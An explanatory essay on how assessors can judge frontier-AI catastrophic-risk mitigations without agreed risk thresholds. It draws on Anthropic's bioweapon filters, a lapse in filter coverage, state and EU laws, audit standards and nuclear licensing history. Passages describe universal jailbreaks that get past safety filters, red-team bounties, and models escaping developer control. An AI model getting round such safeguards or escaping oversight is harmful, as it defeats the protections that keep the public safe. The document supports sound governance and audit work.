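# How an assessor can judge a catastrophic risk mitigation adequate without agreed thresholds

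## What an assessor is asked to judge and what is missing

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will find, measure and reduce catastrophic risks from those models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". People outside the companies increasingly have to judge whether such measures are adequate, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a part on external review. An assessor of an airliner or a nuclear plant can compare the estimated risk with a regulator's published limit, but an assessor of an AI developer has no agreed limit to use, because no society has decided how much catastrophic risk from AI it will accept.

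One chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the risk that people of modest means might use Claude to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company concluded that its models' contribution to this catastrophic risk was "very low but not negligible". Suppose an outsider has to judge whether the safeguards behind that rating are adequate.

Anthropic argues that making a biological weapon takes months, and that a non-expert would probably need dozens of answers from a model, spread over weeks or longer. An attacker would therefore need a universal jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards that works across the whole subject without making its answers worse. Automatic filters read what users type and what Claude replies, and block dangerous material. To find holes in the filters, Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and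 it hires firms to search hidden parts of the web for jailbreaks on sale. Since May 2025 it had learned of no universal jailbreak circulating publicly. It had learned of others privately, from the hackers and from outside testers, and fixing those had taken longer than it hoped.

Anthropic also admitted "significant uncertainty" about how much risk its stronger models pose. It knows little about who the attackers would be or how skilled, and it can test its models only on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Experts disagree about how far written instructions can replace hands-on experience.

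### The terms of the judgement

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. One example is a pandemic that someone started with a model's help. Some laws attach specific figures to the term.

A mitigation is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as the filters on Claude. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) excludes from this term any step that only transfers the risk to someone else or accepts it, so an insurance policy would not count.

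"Very low but not negligible" is a claim about residual risk, the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place. For Anthropic, this includes misuse by attackers who find a jailbreak that nobody has reported, and by people whom Anthropic has exempted from the filters for legitimate work. A single life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions.

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or organisation has decided to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, and gives the hypothetical example of a release that raises the chance of a malicious actor acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01 per cent. If a society knowingly accepted that increase for the model's benefits, the decision would show something about its risk tolerance, but a company that accepted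 it without telling anyone would have made that decision for society.

A risk threshold expresses tolerance as a limit on the probability of a given severity of harm over a given period. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safety measures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens.

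Labels don't reliably show which kind of threshold a developer is using. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework used the name "risk thresholds" for limits defined by what a model can do, which Koessler and colleagues therefore classify as capability thresholds.

### Where the criteria enter

Standards for managing risk differ in detail but share a sequence, which Ziosi and colleagues lay out in five stages. Applied to the weapons case, it runs like this:

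1. Set the criteria. Fix the scope of the exercise and decide how much risk is acceptable, for instance what yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic would be too high.
2. Identify the risks. List the ways in which harm could come about, such as a novice with a jailbreak or a thief who copies the model.
3. Analyse them. Estimate how likely each one is and how bad its consequences would be.
4. Evaluate. Compare the estimates with the criteria from stage 1 and decide whether the risk is acceptable.
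5. Mitigate. If it is not acceptable, add safeguards, then analyse and evaluate again.

The fourth stage depends entirely on the first. Without criteria, an assessor at the fourth stage has an estimate but nothing to compare it with. The fifth stage is affected too, because a developer is supposed to keep adding safeguards until the risk becomes acceptable, and without a criterion nobody can tell when it has.

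The timing of a limit matters as well as its content. Koessler and colleagues observe that once companies have a risk estimate, they have strong incentives to argue that it is acceptable. Setting the limit beforehand leaves them less room to do so, as does having somebody else set it. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set such limits for AI.

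### What capability thresholds leave out

For the first stage, AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, as Ziosi and colleagues found in their survey of the field. Some developers attach an outcome such as "do not release" to crossing a threshold. Others set a series of thresholds, with stricter safeguards at each higher level of capability.

The choice is reasonable because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how many people it will harm. The Frontier Model Forum notes that aviation regulators could draw on accident data and well-understood kinds of failure, whereas AI has little such history and may fail in ways nobody has seen. Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, but in 2024 they still advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions, because estimates of risk were too unreliable.

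But a capability threshold does not contain a tolerated level of harm, and one of Anthropic's own tests shows why. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent against a detailed marking scheme. Those who had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much, though every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic had put the threshold for its stricter protections at 2.8 times. (It applied them to Opus 4 anyway, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.)

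An assessor cannot work out from the 2.8 threshold alone how many deaths it would allow. That would also require knowing how many people want such a weapon, how many of them would turn to Claude, how often a better plan leads to a working weapon, and how many people an attack would kill. A model well above 2.8 may add little risk if would-be attackers are very rare, and a model below it may add a great deal if they are common. Koessler and colleagues made the general point that companies setting these thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely it was to do so. They worried that this would make thresholds too strict, but it can just as well make them too lax.

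Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer has to add protections, but the threshold doesn't indicate how much protection is enough. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that mitigations are harder to justify and calibrate when nobody ties them to concrete scenarios of harm. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", but they didn't specify how much mitigation would be adequate.

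Koessler and colleagues describe how a developer could derive a capability threshold from a tolerated level of harm. The developer, or preferably a regulator, first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to the harm. They use it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back under. An assessor could then examine each step. If nobody set a risk threshold at the start, the assessor can still usefully check that the developer followed its own rule, but cannot check the rule against any decision about how much harm to tolerate.

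### Two questions inside "adequate"

An assessor who calls a mitigation adequate is answering two questions. The evidence question is whether the evidence and reasoning support the level of risk the developer claims. The tolerance question is whether society should bear that level of risk if the claim is true.

The evidence question in the weapons case had an answer that could be checked, and Anthropic first got it wrong. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the new risk report that the company published in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters had not run on the platforms where contractors converse with Claude and rate it to help train it. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic now wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as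 a risk surface". Staff who read the most suspicious transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low" and said that other gaps of this kind had become more likely. An outsider with enough access could have found the fault in February by asking whether the filters covered all the traffic, a question that can be answered without deciding how much risk a society should run.

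Correcting the risk from "very low" to "low" did not settle whether it was tolerable, because there was no threshold to compare it with. Anthropic's own February summary described the risks in all four of its categories as "low" and judged that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because the company would stay in a position to do beneficial things. Anthropic thereby answered the tolerance question itself, though it has the most to gain from a favourable answer. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the governance research centre GovAI welcomed the risk reports for their transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside review can remedy the self-reporting, but it does not give the reviewer authority to decide how much risk everyone else must accept.

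Even if a reviewer had checked every filter and found the original rating sound, the words used for the rating would still cover a wide range of risk. Anthropic cites an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19, so consider an attack that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year if the yearly chance of the attack is one in 10,000, and ten if it is one in a million. These probabilities are only illustrations, but many people would call either of them very low, and a society might accept the smaller toll and refuse the larger. Koessler and colleagues mention "only proceed if risk is deemed low" as a possible way to state a limit in words, but they add that regulators seem hardly ever to use such limits.

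A reviewer can therefore settle the evidence question without being able to settle the tolerance question. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took on an evidence question when it reviewed the argument, in another chapter of the February report, that the risk from AI that automates research is very low. Conversely, a parliament could set a limit of one in a million, and perhaps nobody could show whether Claude met it.

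The questions overlap because how much evidence an assessor should demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is partly a judgement about tolerance. Engineers deal with this through a safety margin, a gap between the estimate and the limit that allows for errors in the estimate. A margin can't be set without a limit. Ziosi and colleagues also report that AI developers often leave such margins out.

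Ziosi and colleagues found that safety frameworks also often lack an explicit criterion for total risk, and that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Anthropic rated four categories of risk separately, but society bears all of them together, along with the risks from every other developer.

Assessors can still reach a verdict in several ways. They can adopt a numerical limit, borrowed from another industry or proposed for AI, and compare the developer's estimate with it. They can choose a baseline, such as a world without the model, and ask how much risk the model adds. They can apply the test of reasonable practicability, under which the developer must keep reducing risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. They can examine the developer's safety argument and look for specific reasons to doubt it. Or they can score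 the developer's safety framework against published criteria.

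## What current laws, commitments and audit standards let an assessor conclude

An assessor's mandate limits what the verdict can cover, whichever method the assessor prefers. As of December 2026, four documents set the terms for developers of the most capable models: a California law, a New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, an EU code of practice, and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. None of them sets an acceptable level of risk. They initially leave that decision to the developer, and they differ in how far anyone else can question it.

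### California and New York

California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, three of which bear on adequacy. One is how the company defines the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Another is how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The third is how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations.

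The law contains no test of adequacy, so the company applies its own. It also doesn't require an audit. According to an analysis by a California Assembly committee, an earlier version would have required audits only from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The version that passed only requires the company to summarise, for each new model, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

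The Attorney General can, however, seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, so an assessor has reason to check whether the company kept its promises, though a company that promised little can easily comply. The same penalty covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. An assessor could therefore expose a company to a penalty by showing that it had no reasonable basis for calling a risk "very low", but not by showing that the risk was very low and still too high for society.

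SB 53 does contain figures, and readers can easily mistake them for limits. It defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
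- carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

These figures describe the size of the harm, but a risk threshold would also need a probability and a period. Suppose one model has a one in 100 chance per year of contributing to such an incident, and another has a one in ten million chance. SB 53 doesn't set a probability at which either risk becomes unacceptable. The word "material" may exclude very remote possibilities, but the statute doesn't define it, and it only determines when a company's duties begin. The earlier version in the committee's analysis put the figure at 100 people. Lowering it to 50 brought smaller disasters within the law but didn't set an acceptable frequency for them.

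The definition also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in substantially similar form, so it already includes a rough comparison with a world without the model.

Much of the evidence is not public. Large developers send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. An assessor who has only the published documents may be unable to tell whether a company followed its framework.

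New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) so far gives the assessor little that California's law doesn't. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster compared the two laws in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and found that the states "mandate identical frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports" and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The developer therefore decides what is acceptable in New York too.

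The main difference for an assessor is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will be able to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Another firm, Davis Polk, notes that the office will share enforcement with the Attorney General. The office's rules might eventually cover adequacy in more detail than the statute does.

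### The EU Code and its safety margin

The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or security, for example. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's obligations also apply to providers that don't sign.

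The Code goes further into the tolerance question than either American law. A developer that signs it has to decide whether the risks are acceptable, and explain the decision, in roughly the following way:

1. For each systemic risk, it defines measurable tiers. These rest on model capabilities, though the developer may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached. Where tiers don't suit the risk, the developer can define another criterion.
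2. It justifies why applying these criteria would keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.
3. It compares the model with the criteria, leaving a safety margin.
4. It goes ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if the systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". If they aren't, it has to take steps such as adding mitigations or restricting the model, and then assess the risks again.

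The second step covers the overall risk, which Ziosi and colleagues found that safety frameworks often leave out.

The margin has to allow for three kinds of error. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance when users connect it to better tools. The tests may have missed some of what it can already do. And the mitigations may work less well than expected, because attackers bypass them or someone switches them off.

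For example, in Anthropic's planning test for Claude Opus 4, the threshold was 2.8 times the score of people with only the internet, and the model reached about 2.5 times. If Anthropic thought that more skilful prompting could raise the model's result by a fifth, to 3.0 times, it would need to treat the threshold as crossed to leave a sensible margin.

This kind of margin allows for underestimating the model, but not for setting the threshold in the wrong place. The Code specifies a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't give a size. An assessor can check whether the developer considered all three kinds of error and has evidence for its allowance for each. To judge whether the total margin was large enough, the assessor would also need to know how often society would accept being wrong.

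Developers must normally also have independent evaluators test the model. Exceptions include when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The Code doesn't require the evaluators to approve the decision that the model's risks are acceptable.

The developer reports that decision to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report, and has to justify it, describe the margin and name the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines, and it can require mitigations or restrict a model. The Commission can therefore overrule a developer's judgement, although it has no published probability to rely on either. *AI Audits*, a memo that compares the Code with American state bills, proposes using the Model Report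 as the core of an audit file that would also serve for bills in Illinois and Michigan. Those bills contain requirements on auditors' independence, their access and the publication of their work.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks in the two-page document. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls operate properly and that staff fix the problems they find. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. An independent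 committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers.

In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes the accord's duty to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models. A company could monitor both perfectly and still release a dangerous model. An auditor similarly checks only whether controls work as designed, which they can do while the remaining risk is high. The accord leaves the company to decide how much risk its controls should allow.

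The September text gave no dates. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date they are to announce a process for putting technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

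A company can meet both deadlines by hiring an auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will presumably use. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The pledges are also voluntary, though the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing the pledges and that Trump called them "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the audited companies will have written any common standards that result.

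### What an auditor can sign

Professional auditors have rules about when they may give an opinion at all. ISAE 3000, an international standard, covers assurance on subjects other than past financial statements, such as whether a company followed a policy or whether its controls worked. An auditor who uses it must first establish that there are "suitable criteria", the benchmarks for judging the subject. (American accountants work under their own attestation standards, which contain a similar rule.) Suitable criteria have five characteristics:

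- Relevance: they produce information that helps the report's readers make decisions.
- Completeness: they leave out nothing that could reasonably change those decisions.
- Reliability: different auditors in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: they are free from bias.
- Understandability: readers can tell what they mean.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". An auditor could not properly give an opinion on whether it had kept this promise. The criterion is relevant, but it is unreliable because one auditor might accept a one in 10,000 chance of a pandemic each year while another rejected it. It is also incomplete, because it gives neither a period nor a severity of harm. Readers cannot tell what "acceptable" means, and the criterion's neutrality is doubtful if the company can settle the meaning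 after seeing its own risk estimate.

Under ISAE 3000, a company can write its own criteria, provided they are suitable and the report's readers can see them. If a developer published a risk limit of one in a million per year, with a definition of the harm and an estimation method that different auditors could apply consistently, an auditor might be able to give an opinion on whether the developer had met it. The opinion wouldn't cover whether the limit was strict enough, so readers would have to judge that themselves.

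The same promise also includes the claim that the measures exist, which is easier to audit. Suppose the company spelled this claim out as "automatic filters screen all traffic to our most capable models". An auditor could then examine it in three ways.

Reasonable assurance is the higher of the two levels of assurance in ISAE 3000. The auditor collects enough evidence to make the chance of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states an opinion in positive form. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater chance of being wrong, and states the conclusion in negative form, saying that nothing came to their attention that suggested a material error.

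A separate standard, ISRS 4400, covers agreed-upon procedures. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of checks, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the findings without giving an opinion. Readers have to draw their own conclusions, including about whether the checks were the right ones.

| Engagement | Possible work on the filter clause | What the report could state |
|---|---|---|
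| Reasonable assurance | Trace every route by which people reach the models, test the filters on each and examine logs for the whole year | In the auditor's opinion, the filters screened all traffic in all material respects |
| Limited assurance | Interview staff, read the company's list of routes and follow up anything odd | Nothing suggested to the auditor that the filters had missed a material amount of traffic |
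| Agreed-upon procedures | Look up the filter settings on ten named platforms on an agreed day | The filters were on at all ten platforms |

The type of engagement would have mattered at Anthropic, whose filters didn't run on its contractor platforms for almost a year. An auditor who traced the routes independently for reasonable assurance should have found those platforms, and the 133 million unscreened exchanges would have ruled out a clean opinion. An auditor giving limited assurance might have relied on the company's list and missed them. A report on agreed-upon procedures could have been correct about the ten platforms it checked and still left readers unaware of the others. Even the most thorough of these engagements would have established only that the filters ran, because the clause doesn't cover how much risk remains when they do.

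The auditor would also have to decide how large a gap is "material". In financial reporting, an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of people who use the accounts. That idea is harder to apply to filters, since a few unscreened conversations out of billions may be harmless or may teach somebody to make a weapon. An opinion piece in Accounting Today argues that the profession should set a materiality threshold for failures of AI systems and adopt the four opinions it already uses for accounts: a clean opinion, a clean opinion with a stated exception, an adverse opinion, and a disclaimer, in which the auditor declines to give an opinion. The proposal also includes a rule that the accord lacks: a system whose threshold came from the company's own legal department, with no outside review, would fail the independence test for that reason alone.

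### How far an assessor looks

A group that wants AI developers to undergo audits has proposed a scale of its own. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define such an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to confidential information. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

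- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The authors recommend it as a starting point for the most capable AI in general.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and takes in risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 demands more again, and is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
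- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out material deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

At the lower levels, an auditor relies mostly on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. That would be a weakness in a case like Anthropic's, where the model and its filters could have passed every test while a separate part of the business ran without the filters. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole organisation because testing one component alone can give a false picture of the total risk.

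They also want audit findings to come with conditions and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold, because AI systems can change within days. A finding that the filters cover all traffic would need to be rechecked whenever the company opened a new route to the model.

The levels measure confidence in the auditor's findings, so they are relevant to the evidence question. The paper proposes that auditors check a company against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice, and that they be free to define their own metrics and criteria rather than simply accept the company's. That freedom would help an auditor who thought a test was too easy, but even an audit at AAL-4 would not answer the tolerance question.

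The industry's own body divides up the work by purpose. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions that outsiders can serve for its member companies:

- Confirmation: the outsider checks the developer's own work, by repeating tests, examining whether they measure the right thing, or following the reasoning from the results to the conclusion about safety.
- Robustness: the outsider applies different methods, including attempts to get round the safeguards.
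- Supplementation: the outsider contributes expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance in a classified field.

An outsider doing confirmation could ask whether writing a plan for a biological weapon over two days is a fair test of someone's ability to make one. An outsider testing robustness could try to jailbreak the filters. Both would bear directly on whether a developer's risk rating is sound. Supplementation is less about testing the developer's claims, so an outside firm's involvement doesn't by itself mean that anyone independent has checked them.

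The Forum says that after a model crosses a capability threshold and receives mitigations, developers themselves "evaluate their effectiveness and whether the residual risk is acceptable". Outsiders may then examine the evidence. In one of the Forum's examples, experts review whether the evidence shows that training reduces harmful outputs "to acceptable levels". An auditor working under ISAE 3000 would find that phrase a problem. The Forum also acknowledges that the field lacks technical standards for evaluating capabilities, and that this makes different assessors' results hard to compare.

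### Rules for the auditors themselves

In November 2026, before the accord had any deadlines, the head of an assessment firm objected that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could both satisfy the accord with assessments of very different rigour. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then audit them. It could also agree to a narrow scope and produce a favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of auditors' work.

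Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN makes a similar demand in *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary published by Federal News Network. He argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from "being undercut" by those who don't do the work properly.

Both firms stand to gain from accreditation rules, which would tend to favour established firms over newcomers, including small research groups that may know more about AI models. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, and A-LIGN's *Patrick Sullivan* page advertises certification under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, among other services. The complaint is still fair, since an auditor whom the company selects and pays has reasons to be lenient. But the remedies would apply to the auditor and leave the criteria unchanged, so even an accredited, independent firm would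 have to work with whatever minimum standards the companies adopt in January.

Fathom, a think tank, has proposed a system that would give the government more say. *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports how Shana Mansbach, Fathom's head of strategy, described the plan at a panel in February. The government would authorise competing independent verification organisations to test whether AI systems achieved outcomes that regulators had defined, such as child safety or controllability. If someone later sued a developer that had passed, the court would presume that the developer had met a heightened standard of care, unless the other side proved otherwise. Verification might also help the developer get insurance and attract customers.

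This arrangement would let public regulators choose the outcomes, which the accord does not. It would help with the tolerance question only if regulators also said how much of each outcome was enough. For "controllability", for example, a verifier would still need to know what chance of losing control was too high. If regulators did not specify this, verifiers would have to decide it while competing for developers' business, and the lenient ones might attract the most customers.

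Hiroki Hibuka, a professor of law at Kyoto University, told the same panel that deciding on acceptable levels of safety requires democratic debate, for example about how many deaths from self-driving cars a society would tolerate. Such a decision doesn't have to begin with a number. The US Congress, for example, told its nuclear regulator to ensure "adequate protection" of the public and let the regulator work out what that meant.

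## How nuclear regulators judged safety before and after they had numbers

American regulators licensed reactors for about three decades before they adopted a numerical goal for the risk to the public, so their record shows how an official body can judge a hazard adequately controlled without an agreed limit. Their duty to ensure "adequate protection" dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies build nuclear power plants. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of licensing the plants, and in 1974 it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to take over.

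### Licensing without a limit

The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes how the Atomic Energy Commission explained its approach to Congress in 1956. Engineers had to recognise every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, design and run the reactor so that the probability of such accidents fell to "an acceptable minimum", and use containment and distance to protect people if one happened. The Commission didn't state what probability was acceptable, and it could not have checked a figure because nobody yet had a method for calculating the risk from a reactor.

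Regulators worked instead with design-basis accidents, a list of severe mishaps that a plant must be able to survive. The best known is the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a large pipe breaks and the water that cools the fuel escapes. The analysis goes roughly like this:

1. Assume that the pipe breaks, without asking how often that would happen.
2. Add pessimistic assumptions, for instance that a piece of emergency equipment fails at the same moment.
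3. Calculate what happens to the fuel and how much radiation could reach the public.
4. Compare the results with fixed engineering limits. Under a rule from the 1970s, for example, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

An assessor can carry out the fourth step without knowing how much risk society tolerates. Two competent engineers who start from the same assumptions should reach similar temperatures, so the step gives an auditor a far better criterion than "acceptable". But passing shows only that a plant would survive the accidents on the list. The result gives no probability of a worse accident and no estimate of how many people it would kill. Capability thresholds for AI also lack both estimates.

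Regulators tried to cover what the list missed with defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that the public stays safe if one fails. A reactor has emergency cooling in case the normal cooling stops, and a containment building in case the fuel melts. Regulators also favoured thinly populated sites and required emergency plans. When the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader challenged reactor licensing in a case decided by the D.C. Circuit (1975), the regulators' position was that they imposed "stringent and overlapping protective measures" and claimed "reasonable assurance" rather than absolute assurance. They had never expressed that standard as a probability.

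The NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the agency's regulations. New information, such as the discovery of an unforeseen hazard, can overturn this presumption, and the NRC can then demand more than its rules require. Under this arrangement, inspectors mostly check whether a plant follows the rules, and the Commission decides whether the rules are strict enough.

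The presumption that compliance means adequate protection doesn't extend to an AI developer's safety framework, because no public body has judged the framework strict enough to justify it.

### Cost and case-by-case judgement

In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule on "backfitting", its term for ordering changes to plants it had already licensed. Under the rule, it would normally order a change only if the change substantially increased protection and the benefits justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider cost. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument but still struck down the rule.

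The judges found two tiers of protection in the Act. Under the first, the NRC must ensure adequate protection, and it may not consider cost when it defines that standard or applies it to a particular plant. Under the second, it may order improvements beyond adequate protection and may weigh their cost. The judges rejected the 1985 rule because the NRC had interpreted it as letting cost influence the definition of adequate protection.

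Suppose a new valve would cost $50 million. If the NRC finds that a plant doesn't give adequate protection without the valve, the owner must install it or stop running the plant. If the plant is already adequate, the NRC can decide that the valve isn't worth the money. Whether the NRC can consider cost therefore depends on what counts as adequate protection, and the judges left that to the NRC. They said only that adequate protection did not mean "zero risk" and was "not a self-defining concept".

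Judge Stephen Williams agreed with the result but not with a complete ban on considering cost in the first tier. He argued that closing reactors during a severe energy shortage might cause more deaths than it prevented.

The court also relied on a 1973 decision in which the Atomic Energy Commission refused to count a plant's benefits when judging its safety, holding that a plant "is no safer because it is needed". An American reactor owner therefore could not use a cost-benefit argument like Anthropic's to meet the minimum standard.

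The NRC rewrote its rule in 1988 to keep cost out of the first tier. The campaigners sued again, demanding "objective criteria" for telling the two tiers apart. The D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule without such criteria in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), though it left room for challenges to how the NRC applied it. In 1990, four years after adopting numerical safety goals, the Commission told its staff that adequate protection was "a case by case finding" about a particular plant and site, made in light of all the NRC's regulations, and that it saw no need for a general definition.

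### The first estimates of accident risk

In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed one of the earliest numerical criteria. He suggested judging each possible accident by its frequency and the amount of radioactive iodine it would release. He drew a downward-sloping line on a graph of the two, so that larger releases had to be rarer. An accident above the line would need further precautions.

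Farmer's curve let a regulator compare a frequent small release with a rare large one, which a list of design-basis accidents does not. Using the curve required frequency estimates that were hard to obtain in 1967. Judging each accident separately also misses their combined risk. A design with fifty possible accidents just below the curve is more dangerous than a design with five, so an assessor also needs to add up the risks of all the accidents.

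American officials soon suggested figures of their own. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff proposed that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). They defined a serious accident as one that could expose people to more radiation than the siting rules allowed. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the regulator's standing panel of outside experts, proposed the same one-in-a-million figure for an accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The committee's limit was looser because it applied only to much worse accidents.

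The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, usually called WASH-1400, introduced a method for estimating the total risk. The study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used event trees, which start with a fault and branch according to whether each safety system works. It also used fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to broken parts and human errors. Multiplying the frequency of the starting fault by the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of that accident. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years on average, and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, both happen once in 100,000 years.

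That multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives an example. Suppose the main and emergency water supplies to a reactor have more than a one in ten million chance per year of failing together. The assessor asks for a second emergency supply. But both emergency pumps may depend on the same source of electricity, so the assessor may also ask for one of them to run on steam. The estimate shows where the design is weak, but the assessor needs engineering knowledge to see that a second electric pump might not help.

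WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year and treated its accident probabilities as uncertain by about a factor of five either way. In 1978 an NRC-appointed review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that WASH-1400 had greatly understated this uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, but it supported the method as useful for finding weak points and comparing risks. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

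This dispute concerned the evidence question, and it shows why the uncertainty around an estimate matters as much as the estimate itself. A factor of five either side of one in 20,000 gives a range from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. The central estimate would meet a limit of one in 10,000, but part of the range would not. Lewis's group thought the real range was even wider.

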